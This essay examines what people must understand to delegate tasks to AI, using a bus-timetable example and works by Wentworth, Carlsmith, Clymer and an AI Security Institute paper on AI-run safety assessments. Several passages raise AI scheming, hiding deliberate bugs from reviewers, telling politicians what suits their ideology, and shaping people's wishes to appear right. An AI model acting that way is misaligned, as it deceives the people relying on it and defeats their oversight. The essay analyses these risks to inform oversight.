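Philosophers often explain understanding by contrasting it with knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) observes that a person can know it is raining just by opening their eyes, yet know very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding seems harder to get, and what people understand is usually a set of connections. A councillor can know from a machine-checked proof that the timetable minimises the average wait, and still not know what to do when the hospital changes its hours.

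Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* defines understanding a phenomenon as grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it. These relations include cause and effect, and also one thing being true in virtue of another. A good model also shows what does *not* depend on what. Understanding comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on context. Dellsén has the natural sciences in mind, but purposes have dependencies too. The council wants buses so that people can reach work, school and the hospital clinic, and a bus that ran only after the clinic closed would not help patients. A councillor who understands this can judge a good deal about a timetable without any theory of transport.

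Dellsén also distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding its subject. Someone with a perfect understanding of the phlogiston theory of heat would understand heat poorly, because the theory is radically false. Similarly, a requester could fully understand an AI's explanation of its plan and still be wrong about what the plan will do.

They might not notice, because a bad explanation can feel as satisfying as a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Henk de Regt with arguing that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A requester who asks an AI to keep explaining until everything makes sense is testing for the feeling. A better test would be to predict, for example, that doubling the village's population would get it a second bus, and then run the planner again to check.

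In *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, Linnemann and Michels (2026) say that scientific understanding often includes awareness of the limits of one's models, and object that Dellsén's account overlooks this. That awareness also matters when judging fit. For example, a councillor who knows they have never had to get to hospital by bus will ask someone who has.

### The scoring argument

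A record of correct answers can't establish fit, but a requester could try to build a record of fit and then stop thinking about the purpose. There is a short argument that this can't work completely:

1. A record of fit is a list of past answers, each with a verdict on whether it served its purpose.
2. Somebody gave each verdict, or chose the procedure that gave it.
3. To do so, they had to know what serving the purpose would look like.
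4. The record therefore rests on somebody's knowledge of the purpose and cannot replace it.

Automatic graders also depend on people's judgment. A grader that imitates people's verdicts depends on the people it imitates, and one that counts missed hospital appointments depends on whoever chose that measure.

The argument bears on only one of the four kinds of understanding, understanding the purpose. A villager who misses a chemotherapy session knows that the timetable has failed them, even if they never read the request, foresaw the problem or looked at the proof. Strictly, the argument shows only that the villager must recognise a failure when it happens. This is weaker than understanding, because they could do it without being able to say which other timetables would have worked.

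Applying the record to a new answer takes more than recognition, because someone must decide which old verdicts are relevant. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who consults an AI about a perplexing patient and wants to know how it has done on similar cases. Which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, and she is asking the AI about those causes. The council is better placed, because a councillor who knows what the buses are for and what happens to people who lose them can see that a record from towns is weak evidence about a hill village. So extending a record of fit to an unfamiliar case takes some understanding of both the purpose and the consequences.

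The argument doesn't require the person making the current request to have that understanding, though. A small group of doctors can decide that a heart drug should be judged by survival, and thousands of others can rely on the trials that follow without revisiting that decision. Someone has to understand the purpose, but one person's judgment may be enough for a great many answers.

A scorer might get by with less understanding in three ways. One is to judge late. Where people can wait for the results, as they did in the arrhythmia trial, nobody has to predict them. A late judge can even work out the purpose along the way, as people did when they found out what they wanted by marking a language model's answers. The judge still needs to know the purpose by the time they give the verdict.

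Another option is to judge by a count of results. Once the council has chosen to track missed appointments, a clerk or a computer can do the counting without knowing why it matters. But suppose the hospital moves half its appointments to the telephone. Missed appointments will fall regardless of the bus service, and anyone who has only the count will credit the bus timetable. Somebody who understands why the council chose that count then has to change it, so understanding is needed again whenever circumstances change.

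The third is to judge easier tasks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of people who can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2. If it does, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

Trusting an AI on harder tasks because it did well on easier ones is a reasonable bet for correctness. For fit it carries an extra risk, because harder tasks may bring in considerations that easier ones lack. A planner that has handled one town well, and then two, has never had to decide whether to cut a village's only bus. Someone has to judge whether the harder task raises any consideration like this. Scoring easier tasks can therefore spare people from following how a hard answer works, but they still have to understand the purpose of the task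 and enough about the consequences to guess where new considerations will appear.

### Wentworth's ignorant client

Wentworth (2023) argues more broadly in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that the person who delegates work needs to understand it. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and many people hope that AI will do much of this research.

Wentworth starts with a comedy sketch, "The Expert", in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet of paper, at most two lines can be mutually perpendicular. Ordinary space allows three, and seven would require seven dimensions. The expert tries to explain, but the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

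Wentworth writes that an expert given a partly incoherent request will at best ignore the incoherent parts and do what the client needs. But the expert might hand over something that merely looks right to the client, or make an honest guess at what the client wants and get it wrong. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck whenever people outsource thinking they could not do themselves, and making the AI a better expert does little to fix that.

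In his AI example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. The model only continues text, so it produces whatever would be likely to follow that question on the internet. Colleagues with tools for inspecting the model confirm that it is doing this and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that the answer can be trusted, but the inspection, though accurate, had no bearing on whether the plan was good.

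Developers now train models to answer questions, so that mistake is dated. Wentworth called it obvious even then and said he expected real failures to be subtler.

The sketch and the example show a need for different kinds of understanding. The woman who wants seven lines doesn't understand her own request, since she can't say what would have to be true for anyone to meet it. The boss misunderstands the model's inner workings, but only in one respect. He needs to know what the model's words depend on, and so what they are evidence of, but not how it computes them.

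Wentworth adds that clients like these don't notice they have failed, so they can't improve by trial and error. Better software could prevent some mistakes, but its designer would have to know which mistakes to prevent. He therefore advises people who want to outsource alignment research to learn more about alignment. They needn't become full experts, because he expects partial knowledge to bring a partial benefit.

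The usual reply is that checking is easier than doing. A review posted below Wentworth's essay argues that it would be strange if this were mostly false, because then even someone who fully solved alignment could not convince most of the relevant people, who would be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one. The reviewer therefore thinks careful people could get some value from outsourcing if they moved one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

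A stronger form of the reply is that a non-expert can outsource any achievable task that splits into parts a non-expert can verify. Nobody needed to understand rockets in 1969 to see that two astronauts had walked on the Moon and come home. In cases like that, the purpose is the only item on the list that the client has to understand.

Checking a task in parts works less well when the client has to divide it. Someone who divides a hospital move into ambulances, staff, medicines and records can verify all four and still have no oxygen for the journey, because the division left it out. Dividing the work properly requires understanding its purpose and what could happen to a patient on the way. An AI could propose the division, but the client would still have to judge whether it is complete, which is a question about fit.

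People also delegate to experts every day, mostly with good results. Patients take medicines whose chemistry they couldn't follow, and passengers board airliners that no single person could design in full. This is good evidence that clients don't need to understand the inner workings of what they get. It is weaker evidence that ignorance does no harm, because everyday delegation has supports that may be missing with a superhuman AI. Much of what people buy from experts, such as a simple will, is close to a standard product. Other doctors can recognise a bad doctor when patients can't. A human surgeon knows without being told that the patient wants to survive the operation. But when the work is of a kind nobody has done before, there is no standard version, and there may be no human able to review it.

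### Judging the output or the process

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Wentworth about delegating alignment research, partly because people can evaluate either an output itself or the process that produced it. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, one reader might work through its claims, while another might check the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how the book was reviewed.

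Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective hears a detailed and consistent alibi from a suspect, Bob, and believes it partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an innocent person would tell a story that good 80% of the time and an ordinary liar 5% of the time. A detective who started at even odds should then be 94% confident that Bob is telling the truth. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent the story as easily as an innocent person could remember one, so the same alibi would leave the detective at 50%.

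A manager's checks may catch an employee's honest mistakes in code but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose. Review of an AI's work has the same weakness. How much a requester can trust a passed check depends on the author's abilities and intentions. A requester who judges only the output is therefore making assumptions about how it was produced, perhaps without realizing it.

This makes some grasp of inner workings necessary, though perhaps not much. It can be enough to know that a human colleague is doing their best, but this is harder to establish about an AI. Carlsmith suggests studying its behaviour across many situations and developing tools that reveal what it is trying to do. With good enough tools, people could have strong evidence that an AI was trying its hardest to do what they wanted, even when they couldn't evaluate the result.

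However, an AI's effort doesn't show that its work fits the council's purpose. The planner in the bus example tried as hard as it could to shorten waits. To use evidence about an AI's aims, the council has to compare those aims with its own, so it has to understand its own purpose to evaluate the AI's process, just as it does to judge the output.

Carlsmith thinks the hardest work to judge is what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Neither experiments nor formal proof can settle disputes there in time, so people have to think and argue. He considers humanity's record in these fields much weaker than in the sciences. Judging the fit of a national grid plan before anyone builds it is partly like this, because engineers can simulate the power flows but no experiment can show whether the country has asked for the right thing.

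He proposes testing how far help from AI can extend people's judgement. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields, working with the AI, reach them. He thinks such help probably has limits. A large team of average online gig workers would probably fail to evaluate new string theory, even if someone divided the job into small pieces and AIs debated the difficult points for them. His own proposal doesn't require extending people's judgement that far, since it concerns AI about as good as top human experts, not far beyond them.

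### Grading how an AI changes its mind

If people can't grade an AI's conclusions, they might grade its reasoning. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, responds to the worry that an AI trained by people with poor opinions will repeat those opinions. He would have graders assess how well the AI updates its beliefs on evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. He would have them use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. Graders would then need to recognise good reasoning steps without having to know the right conclusion.

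Clymer thinks people should defer to an AI as long as its conclusions are better than the ones they would otherwise reach, which is a modest standard. To check, developers could withhold everything after 2020 from the training data and see whether the AI forecasts events better than people can, or rediscovers what researchers found later. He also imagines discussing his own blog posts with such an AI. It tells him he is wrong about something, he sees at once that it is right, and it says it has twenty more items on its list.

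Clymer acknowledges that the plan depends on the AI honestly reporting what it has found. An AI might learn a great deal about the minimum wage and then tell politicians whatever suits their ideology. Training for good reasoning doesn't rule this out, and he leaves detecting and preventing it to further research.

If all this worked, people would need to understand only what good reasoning looks like, which is a small part of the inner workings, and not the consequences of an answer or the details behind it. But Clymer's tests measure only whether answers are true. An AI that forecast everything correctly could tell the council how many people would board each bus under every timetable and which villagers would move away. Those forecasts alone wouldn't determine which timetable the council should adopt. Clymer's example of an important question is whether to deploy a model, and the answer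 depends both on forecasts and on how much risk people would accept for what benefit.

His imagined conversation also covers only the errors he can see as soon as the AI points them out. He can't use it to find items on the list where he would have wrongly agreed.

### Safety assessments built on proxies

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do the research that decides whether the next AI is safe. Each generation of agents helps estimate the probability that its successor is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

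Researchers can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. They measure proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, and judge what the results imply about the real system. There is no clear criterion for making that judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic errors.

Training on something easier to grade doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose developers want an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can grade its predictions automatically. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the results of bad tests.

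Evidence can also share a flaw. In one of the paper's examples, ten research papers each suggest that the new AI isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters:

1. Begin with even odds that the AI is scheming. Each paper is certain to reassure if it isn't, and has a 50% chance of reassuring if it is.
2. If the papers are independent, a scheming AI passes all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Ten reassuring papers leave a chance of about 0.1% that it is scheming.
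3. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that every paper would then reassure no matter what. A scheming AI passes all ten with a probability of slightly over 10%, and the chance that it is scheming is about 9%.

A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave the figure at about 9%. Each paper may contain no mistake in its own terms, because the error comes from counting them as independent evidence.

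Human scientists make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers because later work exposes the mistake, but the first sign of a mistake in a safety assessment could be a dangerous system already in use. They also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

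This directly challenges Clymer's standard, since an AI that usually reasons better than people might still do worse here. But it is so far only an argument. Nobody knows how common such hidden errors would be, and the paper proposes experiments to find out, for example on tasks that specialists can grade but novices can't.

The case for understanding consequences in advance is strongest when a developer must decide whether to release a possibly dangerous AI. The developer can't wait and count deaths, as the arrhythmia researchers could, so somebody has to know how the evidence bears on what the system would do. Detecting the shared theory also takes some understanding of the inner workings of the research. The paper doesn't show that a person must have all this understanding. It looks for ways to train AI agents to make these judgements reliably, but confirming that the training succeeded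 raises the same problem of judgement.

### Looking inside the system

When outcomes can't be observed, one option is to examine the mechanism that produces the answers. Queloz and Beckmann think people have to do this. A medical AI that scores 95% on a test of diagnosis might follow the causes of disease, or it might rely on superficial cues that happen to work on test questions. The score doesn't show which, and the difference will matter for an unusual patient. The mechanism that produced the earlier successes is what carries over to a new case, so they conclude that the doctor needs to know about it.

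When a person can explain a subject well, others can usually assume that they can also make predictions about it and solve problems in it. Queloz and Beckmann argue, from studies of the internal workings of language models, that this assumption is unsafe for such systems. They compare a model to a jury that deliberates in relays, where each day's jurors read the notes left by earlier ones, add their own, and go home. The jury delivers a single verdict, though its members differed widely in competence. Similarly, the mechanism in a model that writes a good explanation of a diagnosis may have little to do with the one that produced the diagnosis. A requester therefore can't rely on questioning an AI about its answer as they would with a new employee.

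The case for inspecting an AI's internal workings is strong for a single unusual patient and much weaker for a treatment given to thousands, where a trial can measure the result directly. Inspection also cannot reveal what the patient wants. A patient of 85 might prefer three good months at home to nine in hospital, and a model could not infer this from its knowledge of the disease, even if researchers had established that it had an excellent grasp of the cancer and every treatment for it.

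### An AI that knows the purpose better

But the AI might know that about the patient. It has read what many people in the same position wrote, and perhaps years of this patient's letters. People often misjudge what they will want, and someone who knew what the client in "The Expert" needed would have served her better than someone who took her at her word. If a superhuman AI knew a requester's purpose better than the requester did, understanding the purpose would still be necessary, by the scoring argument, but the AI could supply that understanding.

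The claim can mean several things, which differ in how they can be checked. In its mildest form, it means that the AI knows better than the requester how to achieve what the requester wants. For example, the AI may know that patients need a bus at half past five more than one at noon. This is ordinary expertise about consequences, and people can confirm it by looking at outcomes.

A more interesting version of the claim, also testable, is that the AI knows what the requester will want after seeing the result. Before each decision, the AI and the requester would each make a sealed prediction of whether the requester will be glad of the choice a year later. Suppose that over 100 decisions the AI is right 90 times and the requesters 70 times, and that the AI is right in 25 of the 30 cases where they disagree. If they were equally good at predicting, the AI would be right in at least that many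 of the 30 cases about once in 6,000 such experiments. This would be good evidence that the AI knew these requesters' later wishes better than they did. None of the work described here includes such an experiment, so how an AI would do is unknown.

In such a test, the requester confirms the claim a year later. These verdicts would make up the AI's record on fit. That record would apply to decisions like those in the test, and somebody would still have to judge whether a new decision was like them.

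The test is also flawed because an AI can be right about what people will come to want by having changed what they want. It might argue for its choice throughout the year, or the choice itself might change people, as when villagers who lost their bus buy cars and stop missing it. To separate knowledge from influence, the designers would have to keep the AI out of contact with the requesters until the requesters had given their verdicts. They would also have to include some decisions that went against the AI's advice, to see whether it could predict regret as well as satisfaction. Even then, the choice itself would still affect the requesters, and someone would have to decide whether to count the wishes they had before it or after it.

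The boldest form of the claim is that the AI knows what is good for the requester even though the requester will never agree, however long they live with the result. The requester therefore could not confirm it. Relatives, doctors or a court might, and people sometimes accept their word, for example about a patient who is too confused to decide. But these judges can also be wrong, and they have to understand the person's life and what matters in it. An AI could give reasons that persuade them, but so could a system that was merely very persuasive.

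In many cases, there is also no settled purpose to know, as when councillors disagree about the village's service and the council has never voted on it. An AI could describe what would happen under each choice and correctly predict which side would win a vote, but neither the description nor the prediction would settle the timetable's purpose, because that purpose is whatever the council decides it is.
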